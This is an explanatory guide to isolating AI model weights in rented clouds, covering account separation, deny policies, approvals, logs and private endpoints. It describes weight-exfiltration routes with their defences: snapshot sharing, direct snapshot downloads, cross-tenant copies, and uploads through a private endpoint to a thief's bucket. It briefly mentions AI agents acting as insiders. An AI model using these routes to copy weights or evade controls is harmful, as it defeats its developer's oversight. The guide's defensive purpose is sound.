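# Isolating AI model weights in a rented cloud: building the segment and deciding how far to trust the provider

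## What is being isolated, and from whom

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of what the model can do. When someone asks a language model a question, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce a reply. Developers save the weights in files called checkpoints. Many of the companies that train the largest models keep these files on computers rented from hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers. The three considered here are Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud.

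To isolate weights, a developer closes off the accounts, networks, storage, keys and machines that may hold them from the rest of its systems. Together, these form the weight segment. How good a segment is depends on whom the developer wants to keep out, which may include the cloud provider that owns the machines.

### Why a stolen copy is worth having

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused on protecting weights because a single file holds the product of all the spending on training. It cited estimates of thousands of GPU-years of computing for OpenAI's GPT-4, and training costs of $78 million for that model and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such a model would need the computing, the data and the know-how. A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers into which the numbers fit, and enough computing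 to run it. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Architecture is harder to keep secret than weights because it is small and many engineers must know it, and a thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

The developer also cannot revoke a copied checkpoint as it could a stolen password, because the copy runs on any suitable machine with no connection to its owner. RAND knew of one or perhaps two leading models that had already leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

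### Why the file sits on someone else's computer

AI developers rent cloud infrastructure mainly for its scale, which few companies could build for themselves. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), a promotional case study, OpenAI saves a checkpoint of a training run to Azure storage every few minutes. All the GPUs pause during the save, and lost training time can cost millions of dollars a day, so the storage has to take in a lot of data very quickly. If hardware fails, researchers resume from the latest checkpoint. OpenAI also has supercomputers in several Azure regions and moves data to wherever GPUs are free.

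Renting may also be more secure, at least for a small developer. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and at the lowest of its five security levels it advises them to rely on existing products rather than build their own. A start-up's own server room would probably be easier to rob than a hyperscaler's data centre. But renting also puts more people and software between the developer and its weights, all of them outside the developer's control.

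### A 2-terabyte example

Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The checkpoint is then

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes.

Two bytes is the size of a number in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, list both as common in AI data centres, along with the 8-bit format FP8, which would bring the file down to 1 terabyte. At four bits per parameter it shrinks to 500 gigabytes. Rounding the numbers so coarsely usually costs some quality, but a thief may not mind, and a limit on outgoing data that assumes a 2-terabyte theft could be four times too loose. (Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are usually several times larger, because they also hold the optimiser's running statistics. Nobody needs those to run the model.)

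RAND treats the large size of frontier models as helpful to defenders, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of source code. That holds at the edge of the segment, where the developer can limit outbound bandwidth, but inside the provider's network the example checkpoint's 2 terabytes is very little data. Microsoft gives OpenAI's storage throughput as 10 terabits per second, and at that rate the whole checkpoint would move in 1.6 seconds.

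### Where the checkpoint is readable

Suppose the developer trains the model on a rented cluster, saves it to rented storage and serves it to users from rented machines in another region. The developer is a tenant, which in cloud computing means a customer that shares the cloud with others but has its own administrative space.

In the training cluster, the weights sit in fast memory beside the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the arithmetic. They have to be readable there because accelerators cannot in practice train a large model on encrypted numbers. The developer's training program and anyone who administers the operating system under it can read them. A hypervisor usually runs below that operating system. It divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps each out of the others' memory. GCN (2011), a trade publication, quoted AWS on where its responsibility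 begins: "Everything from the hypervisor down is my problem." Unless special hardware prevents it, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of the virtual machines above it. Below the hypervisor there is also a baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair a server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it works independently of the main operating system and can install firmware and change how the machine boots. During training, then, the developer's software and administrators have access to readable weights, and the provider's hypervisor and firmware could gain it.

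Next, the cluster writes the checkpoint to storage through the data plane, the part of a cloud service that stores, moves or processes the customer's data. Under the provider's standard encryption, the storage service receives readable data, encrypts it before it reaches the disk, and decrypts it for any caller with the right permissions. Someone who steals the disk can't read the weights, but the storage software has handled them unencrypted. If the developer encrypts the file first, the service holds only ciphertext. Microsoft mentions two layers for OpenAI's data, Azure's automatic encryption and "self-encryption", but doesn't say who keeps the keys to the second.

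The control plane is the provider's software that creates, configures, copies and deletes resources and decides who may do so. It can expose a checkpoint without reading it, because changing one permission gives a new reader access. That reader can then copy the checkpoint with little effort. Azure's Put Blob From URL command, which OpenAI uses to move data between its supercomputers, copies a stored file directly from one storage location to another, even across regions or tenants. The data does not pass through the developer's own machines, so monitoring software on those machines would miss the transfer.

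The last stop is an inference server, the machine that answers users. It fetches the checkpoint, decrypts it and loads it into accelerator memory. Two terabytes is too much for one accelerator, so the server splits the weights among several, and each holds its share in readable form for as long as the model is in service. The same parties can reach the weights here as in the training cluster, but in far more places. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from the list of cloud regions offering Anthropic's Claude models that their weights sit in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that if nobody properly clears an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may find remnants of the last one's data.

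The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people whose failure or dishonesty could expose the weights. "Trusted" here means only that the developer depends on them, whether or not they deserve the trust. In the example, the trusted computing base includes the developer's training and serving code, its administrators, the control plane, the storage and key services, the hypervisor, the firmware, and any provider staff who can alter these. Encrypting data before upload, known as client-side encryption, removes the storage service from this list. Confidential computing, which runs a workload in hardware-protected memory, is meant to remove the hypervisor and the people who operate it.

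### Whom to keep out

Five parties could plausibly want the checkpoint or find it by accident. The customer's settings protect it well against the first two and progressively less well against the rest.

| Party | What the customer can do | What it must leave to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's other staff and systems | Nearly everything: separate accounts, narrow permissions, second approvals, network limits | Enforcing those settings as written |
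| Outside intruders | Strong sign-in, private network addresses, prompt patching, limits on outgoing data | Flaws in the provider's software and break-ins at the provider |
| Other tenants | Rent whole machines, encrypt before upload | The walls between customers in hypervisors, storage services and the control plane |
| The provider's staff | Encrypt before upload, keep keys elsewhere, use confidential computing where it exists | Its vetting and supervision of staff, and most of what touches readable weights in memory |
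| States acting through the provider | Choose the country, and encrypt as above | Its answer to legal orders, and its resistance to infiltration and pressure |

The developer's own people come first because the 32 experts RAND interviewed, though they disagreed about a good deal, generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Guo and Tomlinson would now count AI agents as insiders too, because agents act on their own with whatever access their owners have given them. A segment is well suited to this problem because most employees and programs never need to read the weights, and the developer can use the segment to prevent them from doing so.

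The customer can do much less to protect itself against other tenants. A flaw in the provider's shared software can expose one customer's data to another, no matter what either has configured. Researchers showed this with ChaosDB, a flaw in an Azure database service.

A state can attack from outside the provider or through it. A foreign intelligence service may break in like any other intruder. A government with power over the provider can also serve it with an order, or place or pressure someone on its staff. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and it cautions that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The same must be true of a data centre rented in such a country, wherever the developer is based.

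Security plans are most easily vague about the provider's staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling more dangerous models, promised strong protection of weights against attackers that included corporate espionage teams. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state from the attackers covered by ASL-3, the security standard in question. The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to systems that process weights. Habryka argued that a developer's weight security is at most as good as its compute provider's. On this view, an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the servers and extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably breaking its own rules. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied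 that the company applies ASL-3 protections to its cloud deployments like any other. In another reply, Anthropic said the May amendment put the scenario outside the policy, and doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from partners.

Habryka did not think an attempt likely either, and guessed there was a 6 percent chance that any of the three would try within a year. The dispute was mostly over the term "sophisticated insider." Habryka estimated that it covers 50 to 100 people if it means Anthropic's own employees, and 2,000 to 3,000 if it includes everyone at the providers who can get at the machines. Anthropic's side disputed the larger figure. Still, if a company's critics and its own staff can read the policy so differently, the policy does not make clear whether the provider is inside the security boundary. A developer writing its own policy should name the provider's staff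 explicitly.

According to ai.rud.is' summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company aims its ASL-3 protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop those last two groups. It also expects protection to get harder as it adds computing capacity from providers of uneven security maturity. The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and network segmentation. Judging by their names, all ten are things a customer sets up for its own accounts, devices and networks.

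### Shared responsibility

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS handles everything from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the buildings. A customer that rents a virtual machine manages the machine's operating system, applications and firewall settings. With a managed service such as S3 storage, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, while the customer remains responsible for its data, encryption options and permissions.

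The other two divide responsibility in much the same way. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) makes the provider responsible for all physical security and the customer responsible for classifying data, and splits most other duties between them. For sign-in, for example, the customer decides whether to require a second factor, and Microsoft has to make it work. Google Cloud varies the split by type of service but always leaves access policies and data to the customer. It also acknowledges problems with the model: most cloud breaches come from misconfiguration, customers struggle to keep up with changing products, and responsibility for handling an incident is often unclear. Its remedy, "shared fate", is largely ready-made secure configurations, closer guidance and help with cyber-insurance.

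This is a sensible way to make sure that somebody patches each layer, but the customer can't use it to work out whom they have to trust, because it describes the provider only as a party with duties. AWS mentions its employees once in its version, as people it trains. Google Cloud lists confidential computing among its governance tools, as a way to encrypt data in use, but doesn't mention that Google itself might be the party to keep out. Guo and Tomlinson, by contrast, describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and data-centre operators, and name the operators among those whom confidential computing should shut out.

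Customers can inspect roughly the parts of the system they are responsible for securing. ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* observes that customers lack oversight of a cloud tool's underlying security, while the provider lacks oversight of how securely customers use it. For a 2-terabyte checkpoint in S3, the developer controls only the permissions and encryption options. AWS's software enforces the permissions and also encrypts the file, unless the developer encrypts it before upload.

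## Accounts and administrators: who can command the segment

The hyperscalers leave permissions to the customer, so whoever administers the customer's account can undo most of the other protections in a weight segment. An administrator with no right to read the example checkpoint can often grant themselves that right, or use the control plane to copy the file elsewhere. The developer has to decide which of its administrators should have any power over the segment before designing the network.

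### How separate to make it

All three providers arrange a customer's resources in a tree. Storage, virtual machines and keys sit in an account, called a "subscription" on Azure and a "project" on Google Cloud. Accounts belong to an organisation, and the customer can group them so that one policy covers several. AWS calls these groups organisational units, Azure calls them management groups and Google Cloud calls them folders. An identity directory lists the people and programs that can sign in. Azure's directory is Entra ID, and each Azure tenant has one.

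| The segment gets | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud | What this stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a shared account | Resource group | Tagged resources | Labelled resources | Accidents, and staff with narrow roles | Almost nothing |
| Its own account | Subscription | Account | Project | Administrators of the company's other accounts | Separate quotas, networks and deployment |
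| Its own organisation and directory | New Entra tenant | New organisation with its own sign-in directory | New organisation with its own Cloud Identity directory | The company's top administrators, and anyone who takes over their logins | A second login for staff, a second set of policies and logs, harder transfers in and out |

A segment needs at least its own account. In a shared account, anyone who administers the whole account also controls the weights, and companies assign that role for reasons unrelated to the weights.

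Even then, the company's top administrators stay in charge. On Azure, a Global Administrator, the highest role in Entra ID, can take control of every subscription in the tenant. On Google Cloud, a super administrator of the directory can make themselves administrator of the whole organisation. On AWS, when an organisation's management account creates another account, it also creates, by default, a role that lets its own administrators enter the new account with full rights. At many companies, the people with these powers mostly look after email and laptops. For a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, a separate organisation and directory are probably worth the trouble. A start-up gains less if the same three engineers would run both directories, though a thief would still need a second set of credentials.

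### Why identity comes before the network

Microsoft (2025) describes an attack by Storm-0501, its name for a criminal group, on a large company with several subsidiaries. The subsidiaries had their own Windows directories and separate Azure tenants. The attackers already controlled one of the Windows directories and tried to sign in to the cloud as several privileged users, but failed because the company required a second factor. They then followed the links between the subsidiaries' directories to a second tenant, where they found a Global Administrator account that belonged to a program and had no second factor registered. They reset its password on the company's own servers, and the synchronisation software copied the new password to the cloud. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor of their own. Another rule required a device joined to both the Windows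 directory and Entra ID, so they moved from machine to machine until they found one.

The attackers used one command to gain the power to assign roles in all the company's subscriptions and another to make themselves owners. They also registered their own tenant as a trusted sign-in provider so they could return as almost any user. Some storage accounts were not reachable from the internet, so the attackers switched on public access. They then fetched the storage keys and copied the data out with AzCopy, Microsoft's transfer tool.

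The victim nominally had the strongest separation in the table, but linked directories supplied accounts to both tenants. A weight segment's directory should therefore have its own accounts, with no passwords synchronised from the corporate directory. Microsoft recommends this for all highly privileged accounts and advises customers to make sure each one already has a second factor.

In a later case, Microsoft (2026) found a group it calls Storm-2949 using ordinary Azure management features to run code on virtual machines and reach key vaults and storage. Windows Report's *Microsoft Warns Storm-2949 Is Stealing Data From Microsoft 365 And Azure* adds that the group changed firewall rules and vault access settings, and used Azure's Run Command feature to execute scripts inside machines. Neither group needed a flaw in Azure for any of this. (A fault in Microsoft's handling of Entra ID "Actor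 tokens", fixed in 2025, could have given an outsider similar power without any mistake by the customer.)

### Copying a checkpoint through the control plane

Storm-0501 moved the data it stole out over the internet. A thief with an account at the same provider can avoid the segment's firewalls by having the provider's own systems copy the data, for example with Azure's Put Blob From URL command.

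Disk snapshots are an easy way to do this. A snapshot is a copy of a virtual machine's disk at one moment, and an inference server may keep the checkpoint on disk so that it can restart quickly. On AWS, someone with permission to change a snapshot's sharing settings can enter another customer's 12-digit account number, and that customer can then create a disk from the snapshot. AWS has a setting that blocks public sharing, but it doesn't block sharing with specific accounts. If the snapshot is encrypted with a customer-managed key, the owner must also share the key, according to AWS's *Share the KMS key used to encrypt a shared Amazon EBS snapshot*. AWS doesn't allow sharing of snapshots encrypted with its default key, although a user with enough permissions can first copy the snapshot and encrypt the copy with a different key.

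An insider can also read a snapshot without sharing it. tecRacer's *Be Aware of EBS Direct APIs* (2021) describes commands, intended for uses such as backup products, that download a snapshot piece by piece. Each piece is 512 kibibytes, so the example checkpoint takes about 3.8 million requests. AWS's *Control access to EBS direct APIs using IAM* warns that a user with permission to run these commands may be able to read a snapshot even if the administrator has forbidden that user to copy it or create a disk from it.

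An administrator can add a single replication rule that makes the provider's storage service automatically copy every new checkpoint to another account. Machine images, which are templates for starting virtual machines, are another route, because an image made from an inference server can include the contents of its disk. AWS documents how to share an encrypted image and start a machine from it in a second account. Changing the permissions on a root key can be just as damaging, since it can let a thief read ciphertext they already hold.

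All these actions go through the provider's management commands, so a policy set above the segment's account can block even that account's own administrators from most of them.

| Action | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share or download a disk snapshot | Service control policy against changes to snapshot sharing and against direct reads | Azure Policy rule that refuses disks and snapshots with export switched on | Organisation policy listing the projects that may use the segment's disks, snapshots and images |
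| Replicate storage to another customer | Service control policy against new replication rules and against writing outside the segment | Azure Policy rules that refuse cross-tenant replication and shared storage keys | Organisation policy on who can receive roles, with a service perimeter around storage |
| Share a machine image | Service control policy against changes to image sharing | Azure Policy limit on which roles anyone can assign | The same project list as for snapshots |
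| Open a root key to an outsider | Resource control policy on the key service | Azure Policy limits on role assignments and vault settings | Organisation policy on who can receive roles |

Rhino Security Labs' *Introduction to EBS Direct API's and Snapshots* gives a short AWS policy that denies the three commands for listing and downloading a snapshot's blocks and the one for changing its sharing settings. A segment's policy should also deny copying snapshots, unless its backups depend on it.

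### Where the deny policies stop

None of AWS's organisation policies grants access. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes the result as an intersection:

permitted actions = ordinary permissions ∩ service control policies ∩ resource control policies.

A service control policy limits the segment's own identities, including the root user, the original owner login of each account. If someone opens a storage bucket to an outsider, that policy doesn't limit the outsider. A resource control policy does, because it applies to every request to the bucket, whoever makes it. According to AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*, these policies cover S3 storage and the key service but not disk snapshots, so the developer has to protect snapshots by stopping its own users from sharing them.

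AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* combines the two, so that only trusted identities can reach the customer's resources and those identities can reach only trusted resources. "Trusted" usually means anything in the same organisation. If the segment shares an organisation with the rest of the company, it needs a narrower rule limited to its own branch of that organisation, or every employee's login will count as trusted.

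Neither policy type restricts the management account, so the developer should keep weights out of it. The policies also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS's own services use to act inside a customer's account. If an administrator turns on "trusted access" for a service, that service can create such a role in every account of the organisation. A third policy type, described in AWS's *Declarative policies*, does apply to these roles. Account administrators can't change the settings it enforces, according to AWS's *EC2 policy syntax and examples*, but for snapshots and images those settings block only public sharing.

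An account that leaves its organisation is no longer bound by these policies. AWS has a ready-made rule, BlockOrgEscape, to prevent accounts from leaving. AWS's *data perimeter policy examples* also forbids users to add outside sign-in providers, which would block the AWS equivalent of Storm-0501's way back in. But the sample rules exempt any identity that carries a certain tag, so the developer must also control who can set tags.

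Azure leaves more gaps. Azure Policy can refuse forbidden requests to create or change a resource, but it doesn't stop someone from reading a file that their role lets them read. Deny assignments override roles, so in principle they could block that access. According to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*, as it stood in December 2025, customers can create them only through a deployment stack, which is a set of resources that Azure manages as one unit. In *Deny Assignment Not Blocking Access to Storage Account*, McWilliams (2025) describes trying this and finding that a test user with a data-reader role could still open the files. Stacks can protect a resource from being deleted or having its settings changed, but they don't prevent users from reading its data.

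Resource locks are weaker still. Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization* (2024) notes that a read-only lock stops an administrator from changing a storage account's encryption key but doesn't stop a user with data permissions from deleting files. Storm-0501 deleted several locks that were in its way. Azure Policy's denyAction effect blocks deletions, but Microsoft exempts locks and policy assignments from it to keep customers from locking themselves out. An Azure customer should set its policies on a management group above the segment's subscription, have different people administer the group and the subscription, and keep the number of Global Administrators very small.

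Google Cloud has organisation policies, which restrict how customers can configure resources, and separate deny policies, which withhold chosen permissions regardless of a person's roles. Its restriction on which domains can receive roles applies only to new grants, so someone has to find and remove earlier grants that it would now block.

### Temporary access and second approvals

Administrators still need access to the segment sometimes, for instance to repair a server that holds weights. Suppose each needs it for four hours a month. If their rights are permanent, a thief who steals one administrator's login can use it during any of the year's 8,760 hours. If the rights exist only while the administrator needs them, the thief can use it during only 48 of those hours.

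Azure's Privileged Identity Management and Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager let a user request a role for a fixed period and can require someone else's approval. AWS issues temporary credentials, which last up to 12 hours when a user takes on a role directly, but the customer usually has to add the approval step using its own or third-party software. Removing someone from the list of users may not cancel credentials AWS has already issued, so sessions should be short.

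A thief who controls an administrator's login can also request access, which is why a second person's approval matters. McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights and had built its own tool for granting temporary permissions. Requiring approval fails if one person can change the rule alone. On Azure, as Journey of the Geek explains, someone with permission to assign roles can by default assign any role to themselves, although newer conditions can limit this. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers, or reset an approver's password and second factor, can also get around the rule indirectly.

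The developer also needs emergency accounts in case the sign-in or approval system breaks. These accounts have to skip some of the normal rules, which makes them attractive to steal. Two are usually enough, each with a hardware security key kept in a safe that no one can open alone. The accounts are for restoring normal access, so they don't need permission to read the checkpoint. Any sign-in with one should immediately alert someone, even at night.

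### Programs with administrator rights

Storm-0501 got into the cloud through a program's account. Programs can't answer a prompt on a phone, so companies tend to exempt such accounts from second factors and then forget about the accounts. A better method is to give each virtual machine an identity from the provider, with credentials that change automatically and no password to steal. But anyone who can attach that identity to their own machine gets all its permissions. On AWS, the customer can restrict who may attach an identity. Microsoft is previewing a feature that limits the types of resource an identity can be assigned to.

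Deployment pipelines, which turn reviewed code into running systems, are easy to leave off a list of administrators. A pipeline that can create servers and permissions in the segment has an administrator's power, and so does anyone who can change its code, its settings or the software it downloads. That includes an AI coding agent that can approve its own changes. The segment should have its own pipeline, and a second person should approve every change. The pipeline doesn't need permission to read the checkpoint to start an inference server, and a policy set above the account should stop it from expanding its own permissions.

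Backup and security products need the same scrutiny, because many of them request permission to read every disk. Recorded Future (2026) warns that attackers who compromise a supplier inherit its permissions, sometimes in many customers' clouds at once.

### Logs the segment's administrators cannot alter

The segment should send its logs to a separate account with different administrators, because an administrator who copies the weights will want to erase the evidence. Storage rules in that account should prevent anyone from changing or deleting the logs for a fixed period. On AWS, the management account can set up logging for the whole organisation, and administrators of the other accounts can't turn it off.

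The developer must also choose what to log. AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, records management actions by default. Reads of stored files and direct downloads of snapshots count as "data events", and tecRacer stresses that the customer must switch on logging for these. Without it, the 3.8 million requests in the snapshot example would not be logged. AWS records a separate event when another account copies a shared snapshot or makes a disk from it. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure RBAC documentation*, a Global Administrator's takeover of the subscriptions appears in the Entra directory's audit log, so a developer who collects only the subscription's own log would miss it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* repeats Microsoft's advice to keep key vault logs for up to a year.

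Logs are a poor substitute for the deny policies because CloudTrail typically takes about five minutes to deliver a record, and someone can share a snapshot with one command in that time.

### A researcher runs an evaluation

Suppose a researcher wants to put 5,000 test questions to the model, which runs in a segment on AWS. The researcher needs the model's answers but doesn't need to read the checkpoint, so the evaluation program runs on a separate machine and sends the questions to an inference server inside the segment.

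| Permission | Who holds it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a request naming the checkpoint and the test | Researcher | On leaving the team |
| Start one inference server from an approved image | Pipeline | 09:30 |
| Read this checkpoint and use its root key to decrypt it | Inference server's identity | 10:00 |
| Send questions to the server | Evaluation program | 17:00 |
| Write answers to a results folder | Evaluation program | 17:00 |
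| Read the results folder | Researcher | After 30 days |

The researcher submits the request at 09:00. An engineer from another team checks the checkpoint's name, the test and the 10:00 closing time, and approves the request at 09:20. The pipeline then starts the server and attaches permissions with a date condition, as in AWS's example for snapshots. AWS checks the condition at each request, so from 10:00 it refuses any new attempt to read the file, even though the server's credentials are still valid. Forty minutes is enough to read a 2-terabyte checkpoint, which takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

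The weights stay readable in the server's memory after 10:00, until the pipeline deletes the server and its disks at 17:00 using a standing permission that covers only deletion. If the deletion fails, the weights will still be there even though every permission in the middle of the table has lapsed. An alarm for any inference server more than eight hours old would catch this. If the server crashes at noon, the researcher has to ask for a new approval, which will be annoying and will tempt someone to lengthen the window.

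Some research can't work this way, because a researcher's code for studying the model's internal calculations may have to run on the same machine as the weights, where it could copy them into its results. The engineer then has to approve the exact version of the code, and the segment has to cap the size of the results. A 1-gigabyte cap would let out at most a two-thousandth of the checkpoint per run, so somebody also has to count the runs.

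The next morning, a member of the security team compares the approval with the logs in the separate account. The logs should show one server identity reading one checkpoint between 09:20 and 10:00, and the team should investigate any other read.

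## Virtual networks, private endpoints and limits on outgoing data

In the evaluation example, one inference server could read the checkpoint for 40 minutes. Its permissions determined which file it could read, but where it could send the contents depended on the network. The network should let the server fetch 2 terabytes from storage within minutes and send very little anywhere else.

### Building the network in order

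A virtual network is a private address space that the provider's software creates on top of its physical cables and switches. The customer picks a range of addresses, such as 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255, which has room for about 65,000 machines.

The network should have no route to the internet. On AWS, the customer doesn't add an internet gateway or a NAT gateway, which lets machines with private addresses open outgoing connections. A new Google Cloud network comes with a default internet route, which the customer has to delete. On Azure, subnets created under older defaults let machines reach the internet even if nobody gave them a public address, so the customer should mark each subnet as private. The segment also shouldn't connect directly to the company's office network, because any proxy server there would become a way out.

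Next, the customer divides the network into subnets by what the machines in them need to do.

| Subnet | What it contains | Connections it may open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training and inference servers | To the private endpoints, and between servers in one training job |
| Endpoints | Private addresses for storage, keys, logs and approved software | None |
| Gateway | A proxy that passes questions in and answers out | To inference servers |
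| Entry | A relay for administrators | To the weights subnet, for management only |

Firewall rules then deny everything the table doesn't list. The customer has to write the outgoing rules because all three providers block most incoming connections by default but let machines open outgoing ones. These firewalls also let replies through on any connection they have allowed, so an inference server that can't open any outside connections still sends data out in its answers.

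OpenAI used the same approach on Azure when it published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). It blocked outgoing traffic from its research environment unless the destination was on a list, and it kept the list short by using private links wherever Azure offered them. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes requires exceptions. Each exception should have an expiry date, as a temporary role does, or the list will keep growing.

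Administrators enter through the relay, which can be Azure Bastion, AWS Session Manager or Google Cloud's Identity-Aware Proxy. All three let them reach a server that has no public address. A session carries data both ways, so the relay should block file transfers and connections forwarded through it to other machines. The provider's web console also needs a limit, such as AWS's Console Private Access, which can restrict users to resources in the company's own organisation after they sign in.

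Code should enter as finished software images. The pipeline builds an image outside the segment, a second person approves it, and the servers fetch it through a private endpoint with read-only permission. This separation can break existing pipelines. The security company Native points out that Google's Cloud Build machines run outside a customer's service perimeter by default, so a build that needs something inside will fail. A pipeline that only delivers images doesn't need broad access to the segment, even though granting it would fix such failures.

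### What a private endpoint does to a storage request

Cloud storage is normally a public service. Anyone on the internet can look up the address of an Azure storage account and send it a request, and the service decides from the caller's credentials whether to answer. A server with no internet route can't reach that address. A private endpoint solves this by giving the storage account an address inside the virtual network. Microsoft's *Use private endpoints for Azure Storage* describes how a request then travels:

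1. The inference server looks up the storage account's usual name, so the program needs no changes.
2. Azure's name service replies that this name is an alias for another name, which contains the word "privatelink".
3. A private list of names attached to the virtual network gives the alias an internal address, such as 10.20.4.5. A computer outside the network would get the public address.
4. The server connects to 10.20.4.5, and Azure carries the connection across Microsoft's own network to the storage account.
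5. The storage service checks the server's credentials as usual and sends the file.

The private list of names in step 3 is easy to get wrong, especially if the company runs its own name servers and they don't forward these lookups. The server then gets the public address instead of the private one. If the network has no internet route, the connection fails, which is inconvenient but safe. If it still has a route, the connection may succeed over the public path without anyone noticing. Similarly, Google Cloud's *About accessing global Google APIs through endpoints* warns that the special names for its private endpoints resolve to public addresses without the right private zone.

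A storage account's public endpoint stays open after the customer creates a private one. Azure's storage firewall governs only the public endpoint, so the customer has to deny traffic there in a separate step. Microsoft's *Implement private endpoints for storage accounts* adds that firewall rules can block traffic but leave the public endpoint in place, while a customer with private endpoints can disable it altogether. If the customer does neither, a thief with stolen credentials can download the checkpoint over the internet without touching the segment's network. Storm-0501 re-enabled public access to its victim's storage accounts, so a policy set above the segment's subscription should keep public access disabled.

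On AWS and Google Cloud, all customers share the storage service's public addresses, and nobody can switch them off for a single bucket (a storage container). The customer can instead have the service refuse requests that arrive that way. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* gives a bucket policy that denies reading, writing and deleting files unless the request comes through a named endpoint. It warns that the policy also blocks these actions in the AWS web console, but this is an advantage for a weight segment.

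Azure's older "service endpoints" create no private address. Instead, a service endpoint adds a direct route from a subnet to the storage service's public addresses and lets a storage account's firewall recognise the subnet. Journey of the Geek's *Network Security Perimeters* explains that this route bypasses any firewall machine the customer runs and leads to every storage account in the service, whereas a private endpoint leads to only one.

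AWS has two kinds of private path to S3. A gateway endpoint is an entry in the network's routing table that sends S3 traffic straight to the service. An interface endpoint uses AWS PrivateLink to put a private address in a subnet, which connected offices and other networks can also use. AWS's *Choosing Your VPC Endpoint Strategy for Amazon S3* says each network interface of an interface endpoint can carry 10 gigabits per second, with bursts to 40, at a price of about one cent per gigabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, loading the example checkpoint would take around 27 minutes and cost $20 each time, though AWS may offer higher speeds now. A gateway endpoint is probably the better choice for checkpoints because it is free, has no throughput limit of its own, and works only from within its own virtual network.

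### When the private path leads to someone else's storage

Suppose an intruder runs a program on the inference server. The network has no internet route, and its firewall allows connections only to S3, the key service and the logging service. Using credentials for the intruder's own AWS account, the program can still upload the checkpoint to the intruder's S3 bucket through the segment's endpoint. The firewall allows the upload because it is a connection to S3, and the data never crosses the internet.

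A private path to a storage service can reach other customers' storage as well as one's own. According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, the default endpoint policy lets anyone use the endpoint for any action on any resource. The customer has to replace it with a policy that checks both who is making the request and who owns the resource.

| Credentials used | Bucket | What should refuse the request |
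|---|---|---|
| The segment's | The thief's | Endpoint policy on resources, and the service control policy |
| The thief's | The thief's | Endpoint policy |
| The thief's | The segment's | Endpoint policy on identities, and the resource control policy |

Customers tend to miss the middle row. Service control policies and resource control policies cover only the customer's own identities and buckets, so neither applies when someone uses an outsider's credentials to write to an outsider's bucket. The customer can apply a rule to that request only at the endpoint.

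Some legitimate work needs exceptions. For example, AWS's machine-learning service SageMaker keeps ready-made models in buckets that AWS owns. AWS recommends that an exception for a partner's bucket specify the partner's account as well as the bucket, because if the partner deletes the bucket, someone else can create one with the same name. AWS's sample exceptions allow every action, including uploads, but a weight segment should allow only reads. Some AWS services don't support endpoint policies, and an endpoint for one of them gives full access, so the segment is safer without that endpoint.

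Azure is safer by default. Microsoft's *What is Azure Private Link?* explains that each private endpoint leads to one resource and blocks access to others in the same service. But this block covers only traffic through the private endpoint. If someone adds a service endpoint to the same subnet, machines in that subnet can reach every storage account unless the customer also attaches a list of permitted ones. Similarly, a firewall rule that allows "Azure Storage" as a destination can limit traffic to one region but still allows any account there, according to Microsoft's *Virtual network service endpoint policies for Azure Storage*. The list of permitted accounts sometimes has to include ones the customer doesn't own, because Azure Machine Learning's managed training machines need access to storage that Microsoft runs, according to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention*.

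An Azure administrator could also create a private endpoint from the segment to a storage account in another tenant. Azure requires consent only from the owner of the storage account, who would be the thief. The customer should have an Azure Policy rule that blocks private endpoints to anything outside the segment.

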